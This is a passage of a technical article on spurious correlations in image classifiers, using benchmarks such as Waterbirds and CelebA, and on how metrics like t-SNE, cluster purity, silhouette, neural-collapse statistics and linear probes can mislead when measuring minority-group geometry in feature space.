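# How trained classifiers arrange minority groups in feature space when labels are spuriously correlated

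## Classes, spurious attributes and the features of a classifier

An image classifier is a program that assigns each picture to one of a fixed set of classes, after training on pictures that people have labelled. In many training sets, the label is correlated with something irrelevant to it, which researchers call a spurious correlation. For example, photographs of gulls and ducks mostly show water, so a program can identify many waterbirds by detecting water. Spurious correlations also occur in text. *Distributionally Robust Neural Networks for Group Shifts* (Sagawa, Hashimoto and colleagues, 2019) uses as a test case a collection of sentence pairs in which words like "never" and "nothing" tend to occur with the label "contradiction". *Rank-Constrained Adaptation for Reliable Real-World Performance* (2026) gives image textures, rare words and clinical rules of thumb as further examples of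 cues that models have relied on, and describes the usual result as high average accuracy but unacceptably low accuracy on some subgroups.

The correlation can also affect how the classifier represents pictures internally. Before a neural network gives an answer, it turns each picture into a list of numbers, and pictures with the same background can end up with similar lists even when they show different birds. Finding that this happens would not show that it does any harm.

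### The feature extractor and the head

A neural classifier has two parts, a feature extractor and a head. The feature extractor maps an input *x* to a vector *h(x)*, called the features of *x*. In ResNet-50, a standard image network, this vector has 2,048 entries. The space of all such vectors is the feature space. The head is the final linear layer, which multiplies the features by a matrix of weights and adds a constant for each class to produce one score per class. The classifier predicts the class with the highest score.

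With two classes, the prediction depends only on the difference between the two scores, which has the form *w·h(x) + b*. The decision boundary is therefore flat, a line in two dimensions and a hyperplane in 2,048. Moving a feature vector parallel to the boundary doesn't change the difference, so two pictures can be far apart in feature space and still have the same difference between their scores.

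Ordinary training, called empirical risk minimization (ERM), adjusts the extractor and the head together to minimize the average loss over the training examples. The loss measures how badly the classifier did on one example. Every example counts equally, so a rare kind of example contributes little to the average.

### Waterbirds

Sagawa and colleagues built the dataset that most of this research uses. They cut birds out of one photograph collection and pasted them onto backgrounds from another. Seabirds and waterfowl are labelled "waterbird", and all other species are labelled "landbird". The backgrounds show either land (bamboo or broadleaf forest) or water (ocean or lake). In the training set, 95% of the birds in each class appear on the matching background.

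Here the bird's shape is a core feature, a property that determines the label. The background is the spurious attribute: it goes with the label in the training data and does not determine it. Each combination of class and attribute makes a group. The supplement to *ExMap*, a method for finding groups without labels for them, lists the group sizes:

| Group | Training images | Share of training set | Accuracy of a background-only classifier |
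|---|---|---|---|
| Landbirds on land | 3,498 | 73.0% | 100% |
| Landbirds on water | 184 | 3.8% | 0% |
| Waterbirds on land | 56 | 1.2% | 0% |
| Waterbirds on water | 1,057 | 22.0% | 100% |
| All | 4,795 | 100% | 95% |

The last column describes a classifier that answers "waterbird" whenever it detects water and "landbird" otherwise. It gets 4,555 of the 4,795 images right without using the bird at all. Its 240 errors are the whole of the two minority groups, the groups that break the training correlation. (The majority groups are the ones that follow it.)

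For this reason researchers report worst-group accuracy, the accuracy on whichever group the classifier handles worst. For the background-only classifier it is zero. The test set splits each type of bird equally between land and water, with 2,255 landbirds and 642 waterbirds on each background. But Sagawa and colleagues weight the group accuracies by the training proportions when they compute the average, so the background-only classifier would still average 95%.

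Real networks do better than that, but their average accuracy overstates by how much. When Sagawa and colleagues trained a ResNet-50 with ERM until it fitted the training data, it reached 97.3% average test accuracy but only 60.0% on the worst group. Its accuracy on the training images was essentially perfect in every group. Sagawa, Raghunathan and colleagues (2020), in *An investigation of why overparameterization exacerbates spurious correlations*, loosely describe this as memorizing, meaning that a large network fits the few minority examples through patterns that do not carry over to new pictures of the same kind. Training features can therefore look better arranged than test features, so it matters which of the two an experiment examined.

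Waterbirds has its own defects. Landbirds outnumber waterbirds by more than three to one, so a land background is a more reliable clue to the bird's class than a water background. In the training set, 98% of the images on land show landbirds, while only 85% of those on water show waterbirds. Hill, LaBonte and colleagues (2025) also point out in *On the Unreasonable Effectiveness of Last-layer Retraining* that some of the labels are wrong.

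### Other benchmarks

CelebA is a collection of celebrity portraits. The task is to classify hair as blond or non-blond, and the spurious attribute is gender. Of the 162,770 training images, 71,629 (44%) show non-blond women, 66,874 (41%) non-blond men, 22,880 (14%) blond women and 1,387 (about 1%) blond men. These counts come from *ExMap*, and the total and the smallest group match the figures Sagawa and colleagues gave in 2019. Some later papers swap the two groups of women. For example, *Out of Spuriousity* (Le, Schlötterer and Seifert, 2024) puts blond women at 44% and non-blond women at 14%.

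The swap matters because it would make CelebA look like Waterbirds. A classifier that labels every woman blond and every man non-blond would be 85% accurate on the swapped figures. Its accuracy on the real figures is only 55%, well below the 85% from labeling nobody blond. The link between gender and hair color in CelebA is one-sided, since 98% of the men are not blond and 94% of the blond people are women, but the non-blond people are split almost evenly between men and women. The term "minority" clearly fits only the blond men. Non-blond women also go against the pairing of women with blond hair, but they are the largest group in the data.

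Coloured MNIST consists of artificially coloured handwritten digits. In *ExMap*'s two-class version, the task is to tell digits 0 to 4 from 5 to 9, and colour agrees with the class in 99% of the 50,000 training images.

*A Whac-A-Mole Dilemma* (Li, Evtimov and colleagues, 2022) introduces UrbanCars, a dataset with two spurious attributes. Each image shows an urban or country car on an urban or country background, next to an urban or country object, such as a fireplug or a cow. The combinations of car, background and object make eight groups. The background and the object each match the car 95% of the time, independently of each other. Both match in 90.25% of the images, exactly one in 9.5%, and neither in 0.25%, or about 20 of the 8,000 training images.

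ISIC, a set of medical photographs of skin lesions, contains a correlation that nobody designed. In the version that Le and colleagues used, 8,349 of the 17,881 benign cases have coloured patches stuck to the skin near the lesion, but none of the 2,513 malignant cases do. The group "malignant with patches" is therefore empty in training, and the researchers had to paste patches onto malignant images to test it.

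### Three claims about the geometry

Accuracy figures show that a classifier fails on a group, but not where that group lies in feature space. Papers on the subject make three different claims about this location, often together.

One arrangement is within-class group separation, in which the groups of a single class form distinct clusters. Le and colleagues describe something similar in a CelebA classifier. Its non-blond portraits fell into separate regions for young people and for people with beards, although it was trained without labels for age or beards.

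Another claim is cross-class proximity, which means that minority examples lie nearer to the other class's majority with the same attribute than to the majority of their own class. For example, a landbird on water sits among the waterbirds on water. *Let Samples Speak* (2025) bases a detection method on a similar claim. The method takes an example's squared distance to the centroid (the mean feature vector) of its own class and subtracts the squared distance to the nearest centroid of another class. If two examples get results of opposite sign, the method infers that a spurious feature is present, and it uses the relative distance to separate minority from majority examples. The two formulations almost coincide on Waterbirds, where the majority group makes up 95% of the class and its centroid is therefore close to the class centroid, but they may differ on CelebA.

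The strongest claim, attribute dominance, is that the attribute organizes the whole feature space more than the class does. If so, a clustering algorithm given no labels would sort the pictures by background first and by bird second. Le and colleagues also make this claim, because their clusters were purer by attribute than by class.

Attribute dominance is hard to establish because class and attribute agree on most of the data. *SAGE* (2026), a method that generates extra training images for rare clusters, clustered the features of CLIP, a network pretrained on images and captions. The clusters matched the spurious attribute with over 90% purity on Waterbirds and CelebA, where purity is the share of a cluster's members that have its most common attribute. But if the clusters had matched the bird classes perfectly and ignored the background, their purity by background would still be 95% on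 the Waterbirds training images, and 86% on the training and validation images together, which *SAGE* used for this check. High attribute purity therefore means little unless it is compared with class purity.

### A four-cluster sketch

Two dimensions are enough to distinguish the claims. Suppose the first feature coordinate represents the bird, the second represents the background, and every example lies within 0.5 of its group's centroid. The table gives two possible layouts.

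| Group | Bird-dominated layout | Background-dominated layout |
|---|---|---|
| Landbirds on land | (−3, −1) | (−1, −3) |
| Landbirds on water | (−3, +1) | (−1, +3) |
| Waterbirds on land | (+3, −1) | (+1, −3) |
| Waterbirds on water | (+3, +1) | (+1, +3) |

Both layouts show within-class group separation, since their four compact clusters are well apart. In both, a head that predicts "waterbird" when the first coordinate is positive classifies every example correctly. A classifier can therefore have separate clusters within a class and still reach perfect worst-group accuracy, so such clusters alone are not evidence of a fault.

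The layouts differ on the other two claims, cross-class proximity and attribute dominance. In the bird-dominated layout, landbirds on water are 2 units from landbirds on land and 6 from waterbirds on water, so they are closer to their own class. In the background-dominated layout, the distances are reversed and both claims hold, but the same head still makes no mistakes.

In the background-dominated layout, a head that depends too much on the majority groups can misclassify the minority groups. *Discovering Latent Groups for Robust Classification* (2026) analyses a model of this kind, with classes of equal size and the same spread in every direction. The best linear head for the majority groups alone weights each coordinate by the difference between the two majority centroids. In the bird-dominated layout the weights are in the ratio (3, 1), and a typical landbird on water scores 3 × (−3)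 + 1 × 1 = −8, which is correctly negative. In the background-dominated layout the ratio is (1, 3), and the same bird scores 1 × (−1) + 3 × 3 = +8, so the head classifies it as a waterbird. The head gets both minority groups entirely wrong, as the background-only classifier does, even though the features would have allowed a perfect score.

In this symmetrical sketch, the head fitted to the majority groups fails exactly when the gap between backgrounds is wider than the gap between birds. Cross-class proximity occurs under the same condition. I expect the two to be less closely linked in a real network, where ERM gives the minority examples some weight and can move the features as well as the boundary.

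Real features are also less tidy than a rectangle.

Cross-class proximity can also occur without attribute dominance. In the bird-dominated layout, moving only the 56 waterbirds on land from (+3, −1) to (−1, −1) puts them 2 units from the landbirds on land and about 4.5 from the waterbirds on water. Cross-class proximity then holds for them, but still not for the landbirds on water, which have not moved. An algorithm dividing all the images into two clusters would put the waterbirds on water in one and everything else in the other. That division misplaces 56 images by bird and 184 by background, so the clusters still match the class better than the attribute. A head with its boundary at −2 on the first coordinate still classifies every image correctly.

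### Two ways to train for every group

Group distributionally robust optimization, or group DRO, minimizes the highest average loss of any group, whereas ERM minimizes the average loss over all examples. This covers every mixture of the groups, because the loss on a mixture can't exceed the loss on the worst group in it. The algorithm that Sagawa and colleagues proposed in 2019 keeps a weight for each group. At each step it raises the weights of groups with high loss, rescales the weights to sum to one, and updates the network using each group's loss multiplied by its weight. The method needs a group label for every training example but none at test time. Since it trains the whole network, it can move the clusters as well as the boundary between them.

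Last-layer retraining does not move the clusters, because it keeps the feature extractor fixed. As Hill and colleagues define it, the procedure trains a network with ERM, freezes the extractor and replaces the head with one fitted on held-out data of any composition. Deep feature reweighting (DFR) is a variant that uses held-out data with equally many examples from each group, so it requires group labels only for that set. Retraining the head can be enough in the background-dominated layout, because it can change the weights from (1, 3) to (1, 0). If the extractor gave landbirds on water and waterbirds on water the same features, no new head could tell them apart.

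## How clustering by class and by attribute is measured

The four-cluster sketch gave each group two coordinates, so the distances between groups were easy to see. A ResNet-50 gives each picture 2,048 coordinates, which researchers have to reduce to a plot or a single number. Because class and attribute mostly agree in the training data, many of the usual methods can give features a high score for the attribute even when the features contain nothing about it.

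### Plots

Principal component analysis (PCA) finds the directions along which the features vary most and plots each example's position along the first two. Two points can't be further apart in such a projection than they are in feature space, so a gap between clusters in a PCA plot is real. Overlap proves much less, because the groups may be far apart along one of the other 2,046 directions. (Some chest X-ray encoders, which come up later, have plots that hide an attribute in this way.)

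The other common plot, t-SNE, preserves neighbours but not distances. For each example *i*, it gives every other example *j* a weight proportional to exp(−*d*²/2σ²), where *d* is the distance between them in feature space. The width σ varies between examples, and a setting called the perplexity controls roughly how many neighbours get much weight. The algorithm computes similar weights for the points in the plot, with 1/(1 + distance²) in place of the exponential, and moves the points until the two sets of weights match as well as possible.

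A t-SNE plot gives little information about how far apart the clusters are, as *t-SNE Exaggerates Clusters, Provably* (Bergam, Snoeck and Verma, 2025) showed. Adding the same constant *C* to every squared distance in the data multiplies each weight by exp(−*C*/2σ²). This factor cancels when the weights for an example are rescaled to sum to one, so the plot stays the same. For example, if two clusters have distances of 1 inside them and 10 between them, adding 10,000 to the squared distances changes these to 100.005 and 100.5. The distances between clusters are now only about 0.5% larger than those inside them, but t-SNE still draws two separate clusters.

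This trick preserves the order of each example's neighbours. Clusters in a t-SNE plot are therefore better evidence of which examples are close together than of how far apart the clusters are. Even the evidence about neighbours is unreliable when all the distances are nearly equal, as they often are in high dimensions. Bergam and colleagues started from 200 equidistant points, changed the squared distances by 1% or less, and got very different plots. They also proved that t-SNE cannot show one point as far away from all the others, and found that it often draws distant outliers inside the main clusters. A few odd minority images could therefore appear in the middle of a majority cluster even if they are far from it in feature space.

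Mixing in a plot is just as hard to interpret. Deng, Lin and Yang (2026), who present the feature-monitoring toolkit *BiasFlow*, compare t-SNE plots of features from two networks trained on CelebA. One network was trained with a penalty that pulls together the centroids of men and women with the same hair colour. Men and women mix more in that network's plot, but the researchers warn that this doesn't establish that the network no longer encodes gender.

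### k-means and purity

The k-means algorithm divides examples into *K* clusters without using labels. It assigns each example to the nearest of *K* centroids, recomputes the centroids, and repeats, which lowers the sum of squared distances from examples to their centroids. Purity then compares the clusters with a set of labels. *Evaluation of clustering* (2008), a section of a textbook on information retrieval, defines it as

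purity = (1/*N*) × Σ (number of examples in each cluster that carry the cluster's commonest label),

where the sum runs over the clusters and *N* is the number of examples.

The textbook lists the lower bound of purity as zero, but the true floor is the share of the commonest label in the whole dataset. If we gave every cluster the label that is commonest overall, we would already be right for that share of the examples, and using each cluster's own commonest label can only do better. The floors for the two standard benchmarks follow from their group sizes:

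| Examples clustered | Floor for class purity | Floor for attribute purity |
|---|---|---|
| Waterbirds, all training images | 76.8% | 74.1% |
| Waterbirds, either class alone | – | 95.0% |
| CelebA, all training images | 85.1% | 58.1% |
| CelebA, non-blond only | – | 51.7% |
| CelebA, blond only | – | 94.3% |

Large random clusters on CelebA would be about 85% pure by hair colour and 58% pure by gender, so anyone comparing the raw figures would wrongly conclude that the features cluster by class. Within either Waterbirds class, attribute purity can't fall below 95%, so a score of 95% means no separation by attribute.

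Purity can be corrected for its floor by computing (purity − floor)/(1 − floor). *Out-of-training properties in frozen interatomic potential embeddings are decodable* (2026), a study of networks for chemistry, similarly corrects a measure that needs no clustering algorithm. It takes the average share of an example's nearest neighbours that have the same label as the example, and corrects it for the share expected by chance, which is the sum of the squared label frequencies. On CelebA, that chance level is 0.75 for hair and 0.51 for gender.

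These corrections account for unequal label frequencies but not for the correlation between class and attribute. On Waterbirds, clusters that perfectly separate the bird classes would have 95% purity by background and still get a corrected background score of 0.81. Weighting the four groups equally solves this, because both floors become 50% and the same clusters get 50% purity by background.

Purity also rises with the number of clusters, and reaches 100% when every example has its own cluster. *Evaluation of clustering* recommends normalized mutual information (NMI) when the number of clusters varies. NMI is the information that the clusters and the labels share, divided by the average of their two entropies, so splitting clusters needlessly lowers it. NMI doesn't correct for the correlation between bird and background either, since clusters that matched the bird labels perfectly would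 have an NMI of 0.67 with the background.

Attribute purity is also hard to compare between datasets, because its floor depends on the number of attributes. *SAGE* reports 72.49% attribute purity on MetaShift, against over 90% on Waterbirds and CelebA, and describes the alignment on MetaShift as weaker. But MetaShift has four spurious attributes, so its floor could be as low as 25%, and I don't think the lower figure alone shows that the alignment is weaker.

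Low purity may instead be caused by k-means. *No Subclass Left Behind* (Sohoni, Dunnmon and colleagues, 2022) found by visual inspection that k-means and a related method, Gaussian mixtures, often missed small clusters even when they were well separated. The bird-dominated layout shows why. If its groups have the real Waterbirds sizes and each evenly fills a disc of radius 0.6, the gaps between discs are at least 0.8. Yet for *K* = 4, the solution with the smallest sum of squared distances splits the largest group and merges the smallest with another. Cutting the 3,498 landbirds on land in half lowers the sum by about 227, while merging the 56 waterbirds on land with the 1,057 on water raises it by about 213.

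Sohoni and colleagues addressed this by dividing each class into more clusters than seemed necessary and keeping only the small ones that a quality score supported. They also reduced the number of dimensions before clustering, which may help for another reason. *The Catastrophic Failure of The k-Means Algorithm in High Dimensions* (2026) argues that the standard k-means algorithm can fail badly in high dimensions and that an alternative, Hartigan's algorithm, avoids this failure.

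### Silhouette score

The silhouette score is the usual basis for such a quality score. For one example, let *a* be its mean distance to the other members of its own cluster, and *b* its mean distance to the members of the nearest other cluster. Its silhouette is

(*b* − *a*)/max(*a*, *b*),

which is close to 1 for an example deep inside a compact, isolated cluster, about 0 for one on the border, and negative for one that is closer to another cluster. Multiplying all the features by a constant leaves it unchanged.

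Researchers can compute the silhouette score for clusters that an algorithm found, or treat the labels themselves as the clusters, so that all pictures on water form one cluster and all pictures on land another. Using the labels is riskier. If every example in the bird-dominated layout sits at its group's centroid, with classes of equal size and 95% agreement between bird and background, the average silhouette is 0.97 by bird and 0.87 by background, although the birds are three times as far apart as the backgrounds. The minority examples have a background silhouette of −0.61, but they are too few to lower the average much, so 0.87 on its own would look like strong clustering by background. In the background-dominated layout, the two averages swap. The higher score identifies the stronger factor in both layouts, but I wouldn't rely on the comparison when classes are unequal, as in CelebA.

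Biologists face the same problem when they combine measurements of single cells from several laboratories. They want the cells to cluster by cell type and not by laboratory batch, much as one would want birds to cluster by species and not by background. Rautenstrauch and Ohler (2025), in *Shortcomings of silhouette in single-cell integration benchmarking*, found 66 publications in Nature Portfolio journals that used silhouette scores to judge whether batches had mixed. On a breast-cell atlas, one such score ranked the worst combination of the data as the best, even though it compared batches within each cell type. This happens partly because the score depends only on the nearest other cluster, so two batches that overlap each other count as mixed even if both are far from all the rest. A two-valued attribute avoids this problem because there is only one other cluster, but the problem can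 still arise with the eight groups of UrbanCars.

Unequal group sizes also distort the average silhouette. Suppose the 3,498 landbirds on land have an average silhouette of +0.5 and the 184 landbirds on water have an average of −0.5. The average over all images is 0.45, while the average of the two group means is 0. *Revisiting Silhouette Aggregation* (2024) found that averaging over groups was far more robust to imbalance in synthetic data, and *When Does the Silhouette Score Work?* (2025) describes the same bias toward large clusters in networks. *Composite Silhouette* (2026) adds that averaging over groups can give too much weight to very small ones. I think that risk is worth taking for minority groups, provided researchers also publish each group's score.

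### The neural-collapse statistic

Neural collapse is the tendency, late in training, of all features of a class to converge to their class centroid. Complete collapse would leave no groups inside a class to find. The usual measure of it is

NC1 = (1/*K*) tr(Σ_W Σ_B†),

where *K* is now the number of classes. Σ_W is the within-class covariance matrix, the average of (*h* − μ)(*h* − μ)ᵀ over all examples, with *h* the features of an example and μ the centroid of its class. Σ_B is the same kind of matrix for the class centroids around their own mean. The dagger marks a pseudo-inverse, which inverts Σ_B along the directions in which the class centroids differ and is zero in all other directions. The trace, tr, adds up the diagonal entries. NC1 approaches zero as the classes collapse, and *Extended Unconstrained Features Model for Exploring Deep Neural Collapse* (2022) notes its kinship with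 Fisher's ratio, a classical measure of how well classes separate.

With two classes the formula shrinks to something much simpler:

NC1 = 2*v*/*D*²,

where *D* is the distance between the two class centroids and *v* is the within-class variance along the line that joins them. Variation at right angles to that line doesn't count. This matters a good deal for spurious attributes. In the background-dominated layout with four equal groups, each evenly filling a disc of radius 0.5, *v* is 0.0625, *D* is 2 and NC1 is about 0.03. It would be 0.03 if the backgrounds were 6 units apart, or 60, or not apart at all.

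Some papers use the same name for a different quantity. *Neural Collapse Dynamics* (2026) defines NC1 as Tr(Σ_W)/Tr(Σ_B), which includes variation in every direction. For the layout just described, this gives 9.1 instead of 0.03. *Quantifying the Variability Collapse of Neural Networks* (2023) lists both versions and a third based on the angles between features. NC1 values from different papers may therefore not be comparable.

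A small NC1 also doesn't mean that the groups have merged. If every example moved a hundred times closer to its class centroid, with its direction from the centroid unchanged, within-class variances and NC1 would fall by a factor of 10,000. But all distances within a class would shrink by the same factor of 100, so k-means run on that class would find the same clusters, with the same silhouettes.

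*Are Neurons Actually Collapsed?* (Yang, Steinhardt and Hu, 2023) showed that something like this happens in practice. They merged the ten classes of CIFAR-10, a collection of small photographs, into five pairs, such as airplanes with dogs, and trained a ResNet-18 on the five merged labels. NC1 fell as neural collapse predicts. They then reduced the features of each merged class to two dimensions with t-SNE and split them into two clusters with k-means. A linear classifier trained on the resulting ten labels reached over 93% accuracy on the original test classes, using the best matching of clusters to class names. This was about as accurate as a network trained on all ten original labels. The test accuracy shows that the clusters were real and not just a product of t-SNE, which can exaggerate small gaps. The effect appeared in ResNet and DenseNet networks but not in VGG, an older design.

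Features may not collapse on the spurious-correlation benchmarks. Hill and colleagues tracked NC1 on Waterbirds, CelebA and two text datasets and found that it dropped at first and then plateaued, even after more than three times the standard amount of training. The values on training and held-out data stayed within a factor of ten of each other. However, the feature vectors they list for ResNet-50 have 100,352 entries (49 × 2,048), so they apparently measured the features at each of 49 positions in the image, before the network averages them. The head receives the averaged features, which could be more collapsed.

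Matrices for vectors of that length would take 150 GiB of memory, so Hill and colleagues estimated the trace from products with random vectors. For the two-class datasets, the shorter formula would have given the exact trace, because it only requires projecting each feature vector onto one line.

### Distances between group centroids

When the groups are known, the most direct approach is to compute each group's centroid and measure the distances between the centroids. This is also the natural way to test whether groups from different classes lie close together.

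Centroids don't show how the examples spread around them. If all the landbirds on land sit at (−3, 0), while half of the landbirds on water sit at (−3, 1) and half at (−3, −1), the two groups are completely separate but their centroids coincide. Yang and colleagues used a table of average squared distances between the members of every pair of classes, which works equally well for groups. Each entry equals the squared distance between the two centroids plus the total variances of the two groups, so comparing it with the squared centroid distance shows how much of it comes from spread.

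Centroids measured from small groups are noisy. Even if two groups had identical distributions, the expected squared distance between their measured centroids would be *T*(1/*n*₁ + 1/*n*₂), where *T* is the total variance within a group and the *n*s are the group sizes. For the waterbirds in the Waterbirds training set (56 and 1,057 images), this is about 2% of *T*, which may exceed the real difference if that difference is small.

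Deng and colleagues condense the centroid distances into two numbers. The first, the Inter-class Bias-alignment Metric Index (IBMI), starts from the direction *u* that runs from the centroid of all examples without the attribute to the centroid of all examples with it, regardless of class. IBMI is the variance of the class centroids along *u*, divided by their variance along the direction in which they vary most. It runs from 0 to 1. For two classes it is the squared cosine of the angle between two lines, one joining the class centroids and one joining the attribute centroids. The second number, W-IBMI (the W stands for "within-class"), compares groups of the same class only:

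W-IBMI = (1/*K*) Σ ‖μ(class, with attribute) − μ(class, without attribute)‖²/*d*,

where the sum runs over the *K* classes and *d* is the number of feature dimensions.

The bird-dominated layout, with its group centroids at (±3, ±1), shows how differently the two behave. Assume classes of equal size and 95% agreement. The waterbird centroid is 0.95 × (3, 1) + 0.05 × (3, −1) = (3, 0.9), the landbird centroid is (−3, −0.9), and the difference between them is (6, 1.8). The centroid of all pictures on water is 0.95 × (3, 1) + 0.05 × (−3, 1) = (2.7, 1), that of all pictures on land is (−2.7, −1), and the difference is (5.4, 2). The two differences point almost the same way, and the squared cosine is

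(6 × 5.4 + 1.8 × 2)²/(39.24 × 33.16) ≈ 0.996.

The same calculation for some variations gives:

| Features | Agreement of class and attribute | IBMI | W-IBMI |
|---|---|---|---|
| Bird-dominated, (±3, ±1) | 95% | 0.996 | 2 |
| Background-dominated, (±1, ±3) | 95% | 0.996 | 18 |
| No background difference, (±3, 0) | 95% | 1 | 0 |
| Bird-dominated, (±3, ±1) | 50% | 0 | 2 |
| Bird-dominated, multiplied by ten | 95% | 0.996 | 200 |

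Removing the background from the features entirely *raises* IBMI, from 0.996 to 1. Because 95% of the pictures on water show waterbirds, the difference between "water" and "land" is mostly the difference between waterbirds and landbirds. IBMI also can't distinguish the bird-dominated layout from the background-dominated one, but it drops to zero when the mix of pictures changes and the features don't. Pooled alignment thus reflects the composition of the classes at least as much as the geometry. Deng and colleagues make this point too, and saw IBMI climb toward 1 in a network they were training to reduce W-IBMI.

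W-IBMI ranks the first three rows correctly, but it depends on the scale of the features. Multiplying every feature by ten multiplies W-IBMI by 100, even though a head with weights ten times smaller would then make the same predictions. W-IBMI is therefore unsuitable for comparing two architectures, or the same network at two points in training if its features have grown in between. A ratio would avoid this problem. In the sketch, the squared gap between backgrounds divided by the squared gap between birds is 4/36 ≈ 0.11 for one layout and 36/4 = 9 for the other, at any scale.

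Whitening, which rescales the features so that they vary equally in every direction, would be a mistake when measuring attribute dominance. With four equal, compact groups, it turns the class-dominated and attribute-dominated layouts into the same square, so one can no longer tell which factor is larger. *Out-of-training properties in frozen interatomic potential embeddings are decodable* uses whitening for a different purpose, to check that a few high-variance directions don't decide which examples count as neighbours.

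### Probes

A linear probe is a linear classifier that researchers fit to frozen features to predict the attribute. High accuracy on fresh examples means that the features contain information that predicts the attribute. The probe must be tested on fresh examples because a linear classifier on 2,048 features can fit almost any labelling of up to 2,049 examples, including a random one, and the two Waterbirds minority groups together have only 240. *Understanding AI from the Inside* (2026), a review of interpretability research, makes the general point that a sufficiently flexible probe can succeed by exploiting noise.

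The spurious correlation can also inflate a probe's accuracy. On data with the Waterbirds training proportions, a probe that recognized only the bird would predict the background with 95% accuracy. On groups of equal size it would get 50%, so probes should be tested on equal groups or within one class at a time. In CelebA, by contrast, knowing someone's hair colour doesn't help to guess their gender, because women are the majority among both blond and non-blond people. Always guessing "woman" is right for 58% of the training images. Deng and colleagues found that probes recovered gender with roughly 90% to 93% accuracy from networks trained by six ordinary methods, which is more than hair colour alone can explain.

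A probe for an attribute may use main-task features even when the attribute's own features would suffice. Kumar, Tan and Sharma (2022) proved this in *Probing Classifiers are Unreliable for Concept Removal and Detection* for features that divide into a main-task part and an attribute part, where the attribute part alone is enough for a perfect probe. If the main-task part also predicts the attribute for the examples closest to the boundary, a probe that maximizes its margin, the distance from the boundary to the nearest example, will still use the main-task part.

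Suppose the majority groups in the sketch stay at (3, 1) and (−3, −1), but the minority groups move a little further out on the background axis, to (−3, 2) and (3, −2). A probe for water that uses only the second coordinate classifies all four groups correctly, with a margin of 1. Tilting it to weights in the ratio 1:6 raises the margin to 1.48, so the probe with the largest margin also uses the bird coordinate. Deleting this probe's direction from the features to remove the background would therefore also remove some information about the bird.

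To prevent this, the data needs to be balanced across groups, not just between the two labels. *Probing the Probes* (2025) trained concept probes on equal numbers of positive and negative examples and found that the probes often reached high accuracy while relying heavily on spurious correlations.

### Visible, recoverable and used

Seeing an attribute in a plot, recovering it with a probe, and showing that the head uses it are separate findings. A probe can recover an attribute that no plot shows, as when the groups differ along a direction with little variance. The head may not use what the probe recovers. *Decodability is Not Causality* (2026) treats this as established for language models, and *Causality ≠ Decodability, and Vice Versa* (2025) found it in image networks trained to count objects. In the final layer, probes could read the count accurately from the parts of the representation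 that correspond to objects, but those parts had no causal influence on the answer. In the middle layers, those parts did influence the answer, but probes could not read the count from them accurately.

The classifier's use of the features just before the head is easier to examine, because the head is linear. With two classes, the difference in mean score between two groups of the same class is *w*·(μ₁ − μ₂), where *w* is the head's weight vector and μ₁ and μ₂ are the group centroids. In the background-dominated layout, landbirds on land and landbirds on water form the same clusters, 6 units apart, whatever the head's weights are. A head with weights (1, 0) gives the two groups the same mean score, while a head with weights (1, 3) gives them mean scores that differ by 18.

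A CelebA network that Deng and colleagues trained with group DRO is a likely real example. A probe recovered gender from its features with 92.5% accuracy, but the network's own head reached 86.3% on the worst group, which would be hard to achieve if it relied much on gender. (A fresh head that they fitted to the biased training data reached only 40.7% on the same features.)

Deng and colleagues also try a more direct test, which deletes the attribute direction *u* from the features and records how much each group's accuracy changes. This test has the same problem as IBMI, because *u* mostly describes the bird. In the bird-dominated layout with 95% agreement and discs of radius 0.5, a head with weights (1, 0) ignores the background completely. Deleting *u* makes this head misclassify over a third of both majority groups and none of the minority, which wrongly suggests that it relies heavily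 on the background.

Changing the input is safer than changing the features. In *Decodability Is Not Validity*, Klein (2026) fitted 70 probes to a language model's internal states to distinguish biographies of surgeons from those of nurses, using data where gender and occupation agreed 90% of the time. Of these probes, 65 were statistically as accurate as the best. A second language model then rewrote the biographies to change only the person's gender. This moved the score by 9% to 42% of the gap between surgeons and nurses, depending on which of the 65 probes was used. When Klein trained the probes on data without the correlation, the shift nearly vanished.

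The same experiment is possible on Waterbirds, where every picture is a bird pasted onto a background. Pasting the bird onto the other type of background and recording the change in the head's score would directly measure the head's use of the background, without group centroids or an attribute direction.

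## Mathematical models of how groups separate

If a classifier is more accurate on one group than on another group of the same class, the two groups must have different feature distributions. Sohoni and colleagues make this argument in the appendix to *No Subclass Left Behind*, without assumptions about the data or the network. Models that do make such assumptions can also predict when in training the groups separate and whether the minority ends up on the wrong side of the decision boundary.

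### Unequal accuracy implies different features

The head computes its prediction from the features alone, so two groups with the same distribution of features would have the same accuracy. Total variation distance turns this into an inequality. For two distributions *P* and *Q*, it is the largest difference between the probabilities they give to any one region *S* of feature space:

TV(*P*, *Q*) = max over *S* of |*P*(*S*) − *Q*(*S*)|.

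It is 0 for identical distributions and 1 for distributions that don't overlap. Let *P* and *Q* be the feature distributions of two groups of one class, and let *S* be the region where the head predicts that class. Then *P*(*S*) is the accuracy on one group and *Q*(*S*) the accuracy on the other. The maximum over all regions can't be smaller than the difference for this region, so

TV(*P*, *Q*) ≥ |accuracy on one group − accuracy on the other|.

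Sohoni and colleagues give the example of two equally large groups on which a model is 90% and 60% accurate. The first group makes up 60% of the examples the model classifies correctly, and the second makes up 80% of those it misclassifies. Guessing each example's group from whether the model classified it correctly would be right 65% of the time. If the accuracies were 100% and 0%, the decision boundary would separate the groups perfectly.

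The inequality applies to the ResNet-50 that Sagawa and colleagues trained on Waterbirds, which had an average accuracy of 97.3% on test images and 60.0% on the worst group. The worst group must be a minority group, because a 40% error rate on even the smaller majority group would pull the average below 92%. The majority group of the same class must have an accuracy of at least about 90%, or the average would again be too low. The test features of these two groups are therefore at least 0.30 apart in total variation. On the training images, where every group had nearly perfect accuracy, the bound is about zero.

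The same inequality holds for the pixels, since they determine the prediction too, and pictures on land and on water differ in their pixels before any training. An accuracy gap thus shows that some difference between the groups survives into the features, not that training created it. (Complete neural collapse would remove the difference, and the gap with it.)

Groups with different accuracies also need not form two separate clusters. Suppose the scores of each group follow a bell curve with a standard deviation of 1, and the group means lie 1.28 and 0.25 on the correct side of the boundary. The accuracies are again 90% and 60%, but the means are only 1.03 standard deviations apart. Two equally large bell curves less than 2 standard deviations apart add up to a curve with a single peak, so a plot of the scores would show one cluster with the boundary passing through its edge.

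The converse of the argument is false. In the bird-dominated layout, the two groups of landbirds don't overlap, so their total variation distance is 1, but a head can classify both perfectly. Two groups of one class can also differ only in their distance from the boundary, with both on the correct side.

### A Gaussian mixture in which the minority fails

Sohoni and colleagues distinguish two causes of low accuracy on a group. The first is inherent hardness, where the group overlaps with another class so that no available classifier can get every group right. The second is imbalance, where a good classifier exists but ERM doesn't find it because the group is too rare to affect the average loss much. They constructed a mixture of four Gaussian groups to show how much imbalance alone can lower a group's accuracy.

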